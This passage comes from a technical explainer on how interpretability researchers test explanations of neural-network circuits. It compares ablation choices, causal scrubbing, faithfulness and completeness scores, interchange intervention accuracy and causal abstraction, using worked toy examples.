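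Mean ablation also has an unpredictable effect on the score. Suppose a network predicts a quantity and gives larger answers when some irrelevant component is set to its mean. The ablation then worsens performance on inputs where the network already guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, but improves performance on inputs where the network guesses too low.

The last reason is that both methods remove variation that the network may depend on. Chan and colleagues imagine a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, a technique that switches off parts of the network at random during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off, and it then performs almost as well. Suppose M2's average output is zero. Zero or mean ablation of M2 then has the same effect on the rest of the network as dropout, so the network uses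 M3 and M2 seems irrelevant. With resampling ablation, M2 still appears to be on but provides information about the wrong input, so performance drops significantly.

This example is admittedly somewhat unrealistic, but it shows that the choice of replacement depends on the question. Zero ablation correctly shows that the network can manage without M2, while resampling shows that it normally relies on M2. Resampling suits causal scrubbing better because causal scrubbing is about how the network normally works. But the drop in performance then includes the harm done by misleading information as well as the loss of correct information. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed another replacement and reported that it improved a method for reading a network's predictions from its intermediate activations.

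### Which unimportant parts to resample together

Suppose a node V has two unimportant parents, R and S, and another node Z has two unimportant parents, X and Y. The replacement activations could come from one random input for all four parents, one input for each pair, or a separate input for each parent. Redwood Research considers all three reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses, because using separate inputs also breaks any correlation between the parents' activations.

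By default, the algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of the same node, so R and S share one and X and Y share another. If every unimportant node had its own input, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. A layer of attention heads drawn as one node would receive one random input, while the same layer drawn as 12 heads would receive 12. The authors also suspect that the network needs some of the usual correlations between its parts, though they aren't sure which. Researchers can redraw the graph to get a different grouping.

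Separate draws permit more replacements, but they don't always make the test harder. Suppose two parts of a network each add the same random error to its output, with a variance of 1, so that the combined error has a variance of 4. If the two activations come from different inputs, the errors are independent and their sum has a variance of only 2. The scrubbed network's output is then less noisy than the original's, which can hide a loss of performance elsewhere. Redwood Research lists this as one way a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass the test.

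### What the dataset can and cannot test

Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another input only if the interpretation has exactly the same value on both inputs. This is awkward for continuous quantities. If a component supposedly stores a proportion, the algorithm won't swap its activations between inputs with proportions of 0.500 and 0.501, even though the swap should do almost no harm. The method's developers see an inconsistency in demanding perfect matches while accepting hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly. They experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis gives each swap a probability, which allows swaps between near matches. Some basic questions remained open, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

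A second difficulty is that the dataset may contain no other input with the required value. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. The only available replacement is then the original input, so the algorithm does not test the claim about that value, and a false claim does not lower the explanation's score. Researchers can avoid this if they can generate new inputs with the required value.

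If two features always occur together, more data of the same kind won't help to distinguish them. They divide the dataset into the same groups, so the algorithm makes the same replacements whichever of the two the hypothesis names. For example, the false rule for the adding network would pass on a dataset in which $y$ is always 0. The claimed value of P, $x + y$, then equals its true value, $x$, and the claimed value of Q, $z$, equals its true value, $y + z$. Every replacement leaves the sum correct, so the hypothesis scores 100%. The error would show only on inputs where $y$ is not 0.

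Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem, because only the few inputs on which they differ can lower the score. Redwood Research describes this as a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct. Mislabelling a feature may be harmless to a researcher who cares only about inputs like those in the dataset, but it can lead to wrong predictions on inputs where the two features differ.

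## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores for circuits

Circuit scores require only a list of the nodes that matter, or of the edges between them, while causal scrubbing also requires an interpretation of those nodes.

Wang and colleagues define their three scores using $F(X)$, the average logit difference over IOI sentences when the network keeps the nodes in $X$ and mean ablation replaces the others. $M$ is the whole network, with $F(M) = 3.56$, and $C$ is the circuit. The ablations apply only to attention heads, so every MLP keeps running, although GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are missing.

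### Faithfulness and the backup heads

Faithfulness is the difference $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so lower is better. For the 26-head circuit it is 0.46, which is 13% of the full network's score of 3.56. The circuit therefore keeps 87% of the network's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still lack parts that the network uses. The Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers added eight of these heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, to the circuit.

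They also scored a naive circuit that leaves out both the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer. It differs from the full network by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it is at least as good as the fuller circuit.

### Completeness and minimality under further ablation

Wang and colleagues explain the problem by imagining a network with two identical, parallel chains of nodes, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The network gives the right answer if either chain works, so $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful even though it is only half of the mechanism.

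Their completeness criterion exposes the missing half by damaging the circuit and the network in the same way. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without the nodes in $K$". If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the network still has $C_2$ and succeeds.

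A circuit with 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing each one takes two measurements over the dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only some of them. They drew some subsets at random, used whole groups of heads such as the Name Movers as others, and ran a greedy search that built $K$ one node at a time to make the score as large as possible.

The 26-head circuit, the best known in the field, had low incompleteness scores on the random subsets and the whole groups, while the naive circuit clearly failed on both. However, the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the network's original logit difference, and similarly high scores for the naive one. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete by its own paper's definition. The subsets found by the greedy search mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had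 an explanation for them.

Minimality concerns the opposite error, a circuit with parts it doesn't need. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ of the other nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The subset is necessary because of redundancy. In the network with two chains, removing one node from $C_1$ changes nothing as long as $C_2$ works. Once $K = C_2$ is gone, the same node makes the difference between success and failure.

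A single bad subset refutes completeness, but to show minimality the researcher only has to find one good subset for each node. For each head, Wang and colleagues usually removed the rest of its group, and chose the subset more carefully when that didn't work. Removing each head as well then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold. A minimal circuit also doesn't have to be the smallest one that does the task. The two chains together pass the minimality test, even though either chain alone is faithful and half the size.

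### The normalised scores

Most recent studies put the scores on a common scale. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two formulas that they take from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In the notation above,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

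where $F(\varnothing)$ is the performance that remains after ablating every node, and $M \setminus C$ is the circuit's complement. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

Arora and colleagues applied these scores to subject-verb agreement, in which a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with both scores nearly perfect on held-out sentences.

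This completeness differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion, but setting $K = C$ in their incompleteness score gives $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, which is the numerator of the normalised formula apart from its sign. The normalised score therefore tests the removal of only one of the 67 million subsets, the entire circuit.

That single check is enough for the two parallel chains. If the circuit is $C_1$, its complement contains $C_2$ and performs as well as the network, so the normalised completeness is 1, the worst possible value. But it can miss a backup that shares a part with the circuit. Suppose node A feeds both B and a backup B′, and the network succeeds if A works together with either of them. A researcher proposes the circuit {A, B}:

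| Nodes left running | Performance | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B′ (the network) | 1 | both scores |
| A, B (the circuit) | 1 | both scores |
| none | 0 | normalised scores |
| B′ (the complement) | 0 | normalised completeness |
| A (circuit without B) | 0 | incompleteness with $K$ = {B} |
| A, B′ (network without B) | 1 | incompleteness with $K$ = {B} |

The normalised scores are perfect. Faithfulness is 1, and completeness is 0 because removing the circuit also removes A, which B′ needs. Removing only B from both the circuit and the full model gives an incompleteness of 1, which reveals the backup. The normalised test would miss the Backup Name Mover Heads in the same way if they rely on the circuit's earlier heads, as the main Name Movers do.

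The normalised score has the advantage of being a single measurement that takes little compute and that anyone can repeat, while a sampled version of the original criterion depends on which subsets the researcher tried. Either kind of completeness also narrows down the candidate circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

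More recent papers use these names even less consistently. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports one minus the normalised completeness and calls it $N$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "necessity" for the accuracy of the complement, which should be close to zero. It uses "minimality" for the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit contains, although a small fraction doesn't show that each remaining edge matters.

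### What each task metric rewards

$F$ can average any measure of performance, and the choice affects which circuits look good. The three most common measures are the logit difference, the accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The last of these compares the network's whole probability distribution over next tokens, $p_M$, with the circuit's, $p_C$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \ln \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

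It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a network is almost undecided between two answers, and we compare two circuits with it:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Logit difference | KL from network | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 51% | 49% | 0.04 | 0 | |
| Circuit A | 49% | 51% | −0.04 | 0.0008 | no |
| Circuit B | 99% | 1% | 4.60 | 1.57 | yes |

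KL divergence strongly favours A, which barely changes the probabilities. Accuracy favours B, because only the top answer counts. If a higher logit difference counted as better, B would score far higher than A, even though B is far more confident than the network it is meant to explain. If the fully ablated network had a logit difference of zero, B's normalised faithfulness would be about 115.

The logit difference also depends on only two tokens. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49% on the IOI sentences, and a circuit could redistribute the other half among other words without changing its score. This is useful for studying how the network chooses between the two names, but a drawback for studying how it comes to predict a name at all.

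KL divergence covers all the tokens and doesn't require a right answer, so a circuit also scores better for reproducing the network's mistakes. But differences unrelated to the task also worsen the score. Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but a shrinking margin between the right and wrong answers doesn't affect it until the answer flips. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, reports accuracy but chooses its circuits by faithfulness, because earlier work had found accuracy alone insufficient for identifying a good circuit.

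### Scores outside the range from 0 to 1

Normalised faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. It exceeds 1 when the circuit performs better than the full network, which can happen if the ablations remove parts that push the output away from the right answer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 attention heads outperformed the full network under both resampling and mean ablation. The score is negative when the circuit performs worse than the fully ablated network. If the full and fully ablated networks perform almost equally well, the denominator is close to zero, and small changes in the circuit's output produce very large scores.

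Such values are common outside carefully built datasets. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on the task variant they came from and on other variants of the same task. Of 817 scores, 125 fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The lowest was −0.85 and the highest was 2.49.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, ran into the problem because they look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question, where no average over a dataset smooths out the extremes. They replace the ratio with a score called normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

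$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

$L$ is the task metric, $q$ is the question, and $q'$ is a corrupted version of $q$ without the information that determines the answer. Running the network on $q'$ takes the place of ablating everything. NDF is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the network on $q$, and 0 if it deviates from the network by at least the gap between the network's results on $q$ and $q'$.

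Wu and Barez compare the scores on three multiple-choice questions about marketing. The metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, which they rounded for publication:

| Question | Network | Network, corrupted question | Circuit | Usual ratio | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
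| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Two of the circuits behave nothing like the network, but the average of the three ratios is still 0.63, which looks fairly good. The average NDF is 0.23.

For a single question, NDF adds no information to the usual ratio $r$, because it equals $1 - \min(|1 - r|, 1)$. Ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 both become 0.7. Unlike the ratio, NDF penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, and it prevents any single question from dominating an average. A small denominator can still distort the score. On the first question, the network's own results differ by only 0.12, so a deviation of 0.14 counts as total failure.

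Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely bad scores on individual inputs often come from this definition rather than from defects in the circuit. They found that scores tend to be worst where the behaviour being explained is weakest. It therefore matters whether a study divides the average numerator by the average denominator, as Arora and colleagues do, or calculates a ratio for each input and then averages the ratios, as in the animacy study. With the second method, a few inputs on which the network hardly shows the behaviour can determine the result.

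### Searching for a circuit with the score

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, tracing influential heads back from the output. Later methods automate the search, selecting which parts of the network to keep with the same kind of measurement that is then used to test the circuit.

ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works through the edges from the output back towards the input. It ablates each edge by substituting the activation from a corrupted input. If this raises the KL divergence from the intact network by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays ablated while the algorithm tests the next one. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

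This is slow for large networks. Wu and Barez put the cost of such methods at two runs of the network per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at the level of heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead:

$$\hat a_e = (e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

Here $e$ is an edge's activation on the original input, $e'$ is its activation on the corrupted input, and the gradient $\nabla_e L$ is how fast the task metric changes with $e$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the edges together. The researcher then keeps, for example, the thousand edges with the largest estimates.

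The shortcut can fail where the network has redundant parts. Suppose two edges carry the values $p$ and $q$, the output is $p + q$ capped at 1, and both values are 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. A slight change in either value leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and EAP discards both edges. ACDC removes the first edge because the output stays the same, but keeps the second because removing it too would change the output. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that, among the kinds of search it compares, only the linear estimate misses every edge of an OR like this one.

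EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each edge scores 0.5 and both can stay in the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP-IG's circuits were much more faithful than EAP's.

None of these methods finds the most faithful circuit of a given size. EAP and EAP-IG score edges separately, but the faithfulness test ablates thousands of edges at once, and their individual effects don't add up to the combined effect. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 17 of 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the same task variant used to find them. A low score can therefore reflect the limitations of the search method.

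A high score is harder to interpret, because circuits are both searched for and selected to have one. The animacy study, for instance, increases the number of edges until faithfulness reaches 85% and selects the smallest circuit that meets this threshold. Its circuits are therefore at least 85% faithful by construction, and the informative result is how many edges they needed. For single questions, Wu and Barez sample several candidate circuits, some of them from paraphrases of the question, and keep the best. A circuit chosen this way can recover about 60% of a model's performance on an exam question with 1.3% of the model's edges, but part of that 60% may be due to the number of candidates tried.

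Testing on new inputs catches circuits that fit only the inputs used in the search, but it doesn't help if the score itself ranks the wrong circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, collected circuits found by four search methods for four language-model tasks and compared them in pairs of equal size. They measured each circuit's KL divergence under resampling ablation and how often it gave the same answer as the intact network on 100 new prompts, again under resampling. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the network less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

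Geng and colleagues attribute these reversals partly to the ablations, which give the circuit inputs that it would never receive in the intact network. When they restored some of the original activations, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared. But some disagreement is unavoidable because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares only top answers, as circuits A and B show. Both measurements also use ablation, so the second is not an unbiased test of which circuit is the real mechanism either.

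Some studies also test circuits on measures that the search did not optimise. *MechRL* (2026), which rewards a reinforcement-learning agent for faithfulness, warns that a high score may be an artefact of the reward. It checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had found by hand, whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether random circuits of the same size fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This rules out that any set of that size would perform as well, but a circuit can beat random edges and still omit half the mechanism.

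### Circuits without labels

The scores test only the choice of nodes, so they would stay the same if we swapped the labels of two groups in the IOI circuit. For example, we could swap the labels of the Duplicate Token Heads, which supposedly detect a repeated name, and the S-Inhibition Heads, which make the Name Movers attend less to that name.

Evidence for the labels must come from other experiments. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a circuit of heads and MLPs also test and explain the role of each node. For the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. The name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they confirmed on random sequences that the heads attend to earlier copies of a token, but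 they did not have time to check whether the heads pass on its position. The circuit would keep 87% of the network's performance even if that part of the description were wrong.

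## Proofs and small constructed networks: where the verdicts differ

Ablating everything outside a circuit is a special case of causal scrubbing, as long as the replacement activations come from other inputs. Suppose the interpretation gives every circuit node a different value on every input. Causal scrubbing swaps a node's activations only between inputs on which the node has the same value, so each circuit node keeps its activation from the reference input. The remaining nodes count as unimportant and get activations from random inputs, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Such a hypothesis attaches no meaning to the circuit's nodes, because it doesn't specify any differences between inputs that leave a node's value unchanged.

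In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues describe their search method, ACDC, as dropping an edge if the hypothesis without it does not score much worse under causal scrubbing. ACDC considers only hypotheses in which each path through the network either matters or doesn't, and it takes all replacement activations from a single second input. Each test is therefore quick, unlike scrubbing a detailed hypothesis. They see the two methods as complementary, with ACDC for a coarse search and causal scrubbing for testing what information each node represents.

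Zero and mean ablation fall outside this equivalence, because the values they insert need not be activations that any input produces.

### Ablation as a model with three variables

Geiger and colleagues go a step further and express both circuit tests and causal scrubbing as causal abstraction. Their high-level model has only three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z is 0 in an ordinary run and 1 once the researcher has cut the connections outside the circuit. If $N$ is the network and $B$ is the behaviour that the circuit supposedly preserves, then

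$$Y = \begin{cases} N(X) & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ B(X) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } B \text{ covers } X \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means that the model makes no prediction. The circuit preserves the behaviour exactly when this small model is an abstraction of the network.

The same three variables can describe causal scrubbing. Any set of replacements the algorithm makes corresponds to setting Z to 1. The researcher's interpretation helps to choose the inputs for the replacements, but nobody intervenes on its variables, so they don't appear in the abstraction under test. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the high-level model contains the researcher's variables, and the researcher changes them and compares the results. This is why only under IIA can an explanation score higher for predicting a new output.

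The reduction matches causal scrubbing's interventions more closely than its scores. Geiger and colleagues equate the score with the share of runs in which the network's output matches that of the three-variable model. Loss recovered instead compares two averages, so errors can cancel. Geiger and colleagues' pseudocode also draws a fresh input for each unimportant parent, all the way back to the network's inputs, while Redwood Research's default runs a node's unimportant parents normally on one shared input.

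### Which explanations pass which test

Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev (2023), in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods*, put IIA, causal scrubbing and the full definition of causal abstraction into one notation and looked for explanations on which they disagree. They included a fourth standard, locally consistent abstraction, which Jenner had proposed earlier. It requires an explicit translation $\tau_v$ for every node $v$ in the explanation, which an optimiser can learn, and it checks one step of the computation at a time:

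$$\tau_v\big(f_v(\text{parents})\big) = g_v\big(\tau(\text{parents})\big)$$

Here $f_v$ computes the node's activation in the network and $g_v$ computes the matching variable in the high-level model. Applying $f_v$ and then translating the result must give the same value as translating the inputs and then applying $g_v$.

Jenner and colleagues report that every causal abstraction is also locally consistent and has an IIA of 100%. They expected no other implications between any two of the four standards, but had not written down a counterexample for every pair. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, instead ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of three of the standards, followed by local consistency and then causal scrubbing. This ranking can't hold in general, because an explanation that names only one of two copies of a mechanism can be locally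 consistent and still lose performance under causal scrubbing, as a small network below shows.

**Outputs and intermediate values.** IIA and causal scrubbing compare only outputs, because comparing an activation with a high-level value requires an explicit translation, so they can't detect invented structure that never affects the output. In the adding network from the first section, for example, node R has no effect on the sum. A researcher could propose that R stores whether $x$ is prime and that the final step doesn't use this value. Swapping R's activation changes neither the network's output nor the high-level model's, so the invented variable passes both tests perfectly. Jenner and colleagues call such inventions "hallucinated circuits". Local consistency can rule them out, because no translation from R's activation to the invented value exists if R doesn't contain that information.

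Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also object that IIA and causal scrubbing skip the intermediate values. They propose four conditions that use explicit translations in both directions. The first is that after every step $i$, the network and the interpretation must agree with high probability:

$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(N_{1..i}(x)) = H_{1..i}(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

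Here $N_{1..i}$ and $H_{1..i}$ are the first $i$ steps of the network and the interpretation, and $\alpha_i$ translates an activation into a symbol. Another condition checks each step separately, starting from the network's own translated activations. The remaining two translate the interpretation's results back into activations, insert them into the network, and check its output.

Both separate and cumulative checks are necessary because small errors can add up. Separate checks that find each of 100 steps wrong on 1% of inputs can't rule out that the whole interpretation is wrong on every input. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and an explanation that does the same with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the explanation has a small error under local consistency. But the motion is chaotic, so after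 enough steps the two simulations no longer resemble each other, and the explanation scores very badly on IIA and causal scrubbing.

Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. An interpretation in which every node stores the values of all its parents therefore passes automatically, because every input has its own value at every node and the algorithm has nothing to swap. Jenner and colleagues say all the other methods reject this explanation. A co-author of causal scrubbing replied in the comments that the restriction isn't fundamental and that nobody had got around to writing up an extension. Another co-author had worried that correct hypotheses might fail under such an extension.

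**Several variables at once.** Early interchange interventions changed one high-level variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed a five-node network to show what this can miss. The possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18. Each node checks whether the input is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. According to a false explanation of this network, two nodes check whether the input is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and only the fifth checks both. The explanation's output is "true" if at least four of these five variables are true.

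Single-variable IIA is 100% because changing one node never changes the network's output, and changing one variable never changes the explanation's output. In the network, the other four nodes outweigh the changed one. In the explanation, all five variables are true on input 7, so at least four remain true after the change. On inputs 1 and 18, three are false, so at least two remain false.

If we swap both "at least 5" variables, with 7 as the base and 1 as the source, the explanation predicts "false". But three of the network's nodes are still true, so it outputs "true". Causal scrubbing also exposes the error. With 7 as the reference input, the two "at least 5" nodes may take their activations from 7 or 18, and the two "at most 10" nodes from 1 or 7. Each of these four nodes is then true half the time, while the fifth is always true, so the majority is true in 11 of 16 cases. On 1 and 18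 the output stays "false", so the average output over the three inputs falls from 1/3 to 11/48.

Palumbo and colleagues describe a related problem with their own conditions. If two neighbouring nodes carry redundant information and the interpretation is wrong about both, testing them one at a time misses the errors, because the intact node masks the error in the other. They sketch a condition that requires replacing every possible subset of nodes, but note that it can't be checked efficiently in that form.

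### What treeification adds

Jenner and colleagues identify treeification as the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods. Treeification copies shared nodes, so a scrubbed run can mix more inputs than any intervention on the original graph could.

A small network shows the effect. The input is 0 or 1, and nodes A and B both copy it. Node C compares A with B, outputs "fine" if they agree, and otherwise passes on B's value. The output node D reads B and C, and outputs 1 if C has passed on a value different from B's and 0 otherwise. A and B always agree on real inputs, so the network always outputs 0. Suppose an explanation includes all four nodes but gives each a constant value.

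No interchange intervention contradicts this explanation. If we replace C, the new activation comes from an ordinary run, so it is "fine". If we replace A or B, C may pass on B's value, but D compares that value with the same B, so the two match. IIA is 100%, even with joint swaps. After treeification, C and D have separate copies of B. In a quarter of scrubbed runs, C's copy of B differs from both A and D's copy, so the output is 1.

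The full definition of causal abstraction also rules out the explanation, because it covers interventions such as setting C to 0 while B is 1. An explanation that satisfied the definition for every possible value of every node would also pass causal scrubbing, because each node would compute the right result from whatever its parents contained. Jenner and colleagues do not list this implication. Treeification makes causal scrubbing stricter only compared with tests limited to activations from real inputs.

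The co-author who replied in the comments preferred to call treeification more expressive rather than stricter, because it lets a researcher write down a claim such as "head 0 in layer 0 matters only to head 5 in layer 1", which is often what the researcher believes. The co-author also saw no reason to privilege a network's ordinary layout, for instance by assuming that whole attention heads are the right units. They added that causal scrubbing specifies which replacements to make as well as how to make them.

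Jenner accepted the point about treeification but was less sure about rewriting the graph. If researchers may substitute any graph that gives the same outputs, their hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. The co-author answered that people care about the graph only as a tool for reasoning about the network. A researcher who mainly wants to predict the network's behaviour can accept the rewriting, but one who wants to know what the network's parts do has reason to side with Jenner.

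### An OR rule for an XOR network

An explanation can also fail under IIA because of what it predicts for combinations of input values that never occur. Suppose a network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, but only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur, each a third of the time. Node $h_1$ stores $a$, node $h_2$ stores $b$, and the network outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. A researcher correctly identifies what the two nodes store but proposes that the network outputs $a$ OR $b$. The two rules differ only on (1, 1), which never occurs.

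The OR rule gives the right output on all three inputs and recovers 100% of the loss under causal scrubbing. Scrubbing first picks an input with the same OR as the reference, then takes $h_1$ from an input with the same $a$ as the picked input and $h_2$ from an input with the same $b$. The two nodes therefore always hold a pair of values that occurs in the dataset, and the network's answer stays correct. The circuit {$h_1$, $h_2$} has a faithfulness of 100% because there is nothing outside it to ablate.

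An interchange intervention on $h_1$ takes $a$ from the source and keeps $b$ from the base. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), both nodes hold 1, so the OR rule predicts 1 but the network outputs 0. The OR rule is wrong only for this pair out of nine equally likely pairs of base and source, so IIA is 8/9, or about 89%. Interventions on $h_2$ give the same score. The correct XOR rule scores 100%.

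It is unclear whether this failure should count against the OR rule. The test found a real error without access to the input (1, 1), and a researcher who relied on the OR rule would predict the wrong output if that input ever turned up. But training never constrained the network's output on (1, 1). If the network output 7 there, no rule with a simple meaning would score 100%, even though either rule would describe the network perfectly on every input it receives.

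The definition of causal abstraction doesn't settle this, because it depends on which interventions are allowed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that Beckers and Halpern's definition uses a set of "allowed interventions", since not every intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse one. It adds that some interventions make little sense in practice, such as setting a person's cholesterol to an exact value, which nobody knows how to do. In a neural network, researchers can carry out any swap, so they need a different reason to exclude one. The OR rule is a perfect abstraction, with an IIA of 100%, if they exclude the swaps that produce (1, 1), but not if they include all interchange interventions.

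Jenner and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a swap takes a network away from its normal states. In the first, some input produces each activation, but no input produces the combination, like the 1 and 1 in the XOR network. In the second, a later node that reads both activations may take on a value that no input produces and pass it on to the rest of the network. Local consistency checks only the node immediately after the intervention, so it stops before this second stage. It can therefore accept an explanation that treats a node as constant if the node has the same value on every input in the dataset, even when a complicated mechanism produces that value.

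How much of this a test should cover depends on what the explanation is for. Jenner argues that researchers who plan to edit activations need to know what happens after interventions, including unusual ones. For predicting behaviour on new inputs, he thinks it is far from obvious which method is right, and says nobody really knows how far stricter tests lead to explanations that generalise better. An explanation used to detect anomalies should fail on some unusual inputs, because its failure is how the researcher detects them. If it had to succeed on every input, the researcher might have to include the anomalous mechanism in the explanation.

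Geiger and colleagues make a related distinction between understanding a network and controlling it. A researcher may be able to steer a network by changing an activation that has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on that activation would have no effect, because every source input supplies the same value. They conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control the network's reasoning without explaining that reasoning.

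### Two copies of the same value

The scores also differ when an explanation is correct but incomplete. Let $a$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two nodes, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both store $a$, and the network outputs their average, which is $a$. According to the explanation, which mentions only $h_1$, the output equals the value stored in $h_1$.

To compute IIA, we replace $h_1$ with its value on a source input. The explanation predicts that the output will be the source's $a$. If the base and source have the same $a$, the output matches this prediction. If their values of $a$ differ, the network averages 0 and 1 and outputs 0.5, which doesn't match. Half of the pairs match, so IIA is 50%.

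Causal scrubbing keeps the right value in $h_1$ and puts a random one in $h_2$. The output is correct half the time and off by 0.5 the other half, so the average squared error is 0.125. With shuffled labels, the network's output is off by 1 in half the cases, for an average squared error of 0.5. The intact network has no error, so the loss recovered is (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.5, or 75%.

Mean ablation sets $h_2$ to 0.5. The output is then 0.25 when $a$ is 0 and 0.75 when $a$ is 1. The difference between the two outputs is half as large as in the full network, so faithfulness on this measure is 50%. But if the researcher rounds each output to 0 or 1, the circuit is always right.

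| Measure | Score of the one-copy explanation |
|---|---|
| IIA | 50% |
| Loss recovered, squared error | 75% |
| Loss recovered, absolute error | 50% |
| Faithfulness, difference between outputs | 50% |
| Faithfulness, thresholded accuracy | 100% |
| Normalised completeness, difference between outputs (0% is best) | 50% |
| Normalised completeness, thresholded accuracy (0% is best) | 100% |

The two copies are interchangeable, so the complement does exactly as well as the circuit. The circuit is therefore perfectly faithful and as incomplete as possible when measured by accuracy. The gap between 50% and 75% for loss recovered comes entirely from squaring the errors, which makes two errors of 0.5 count for less than one error of 1.

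Whether 50% or 75% is the fairer score depends on how bad the omission is, and people can disagree about that. The explanation predicts every output correctly, and it is locally consistent, since the average of two equal values is the value itself. Jenner is unsure that a second copy is "important for the output" if we care only about real inputs. But the missing copy matters to a researcher who wants to remove the behaviour by deleting $h_1$, because half of the effect would remain.

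If the network combined the copies with an OR instead of an average, the one-copy circuit would be perfectly faithful under zero ablation on every measure, much like ACDC's circuit for the capped sum in the previous section. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with such an OR. ACDC found only one of the two heads that feed the OR, and a search that scores heads by their gradients found neither.

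### Explanations that pass without informing anyone

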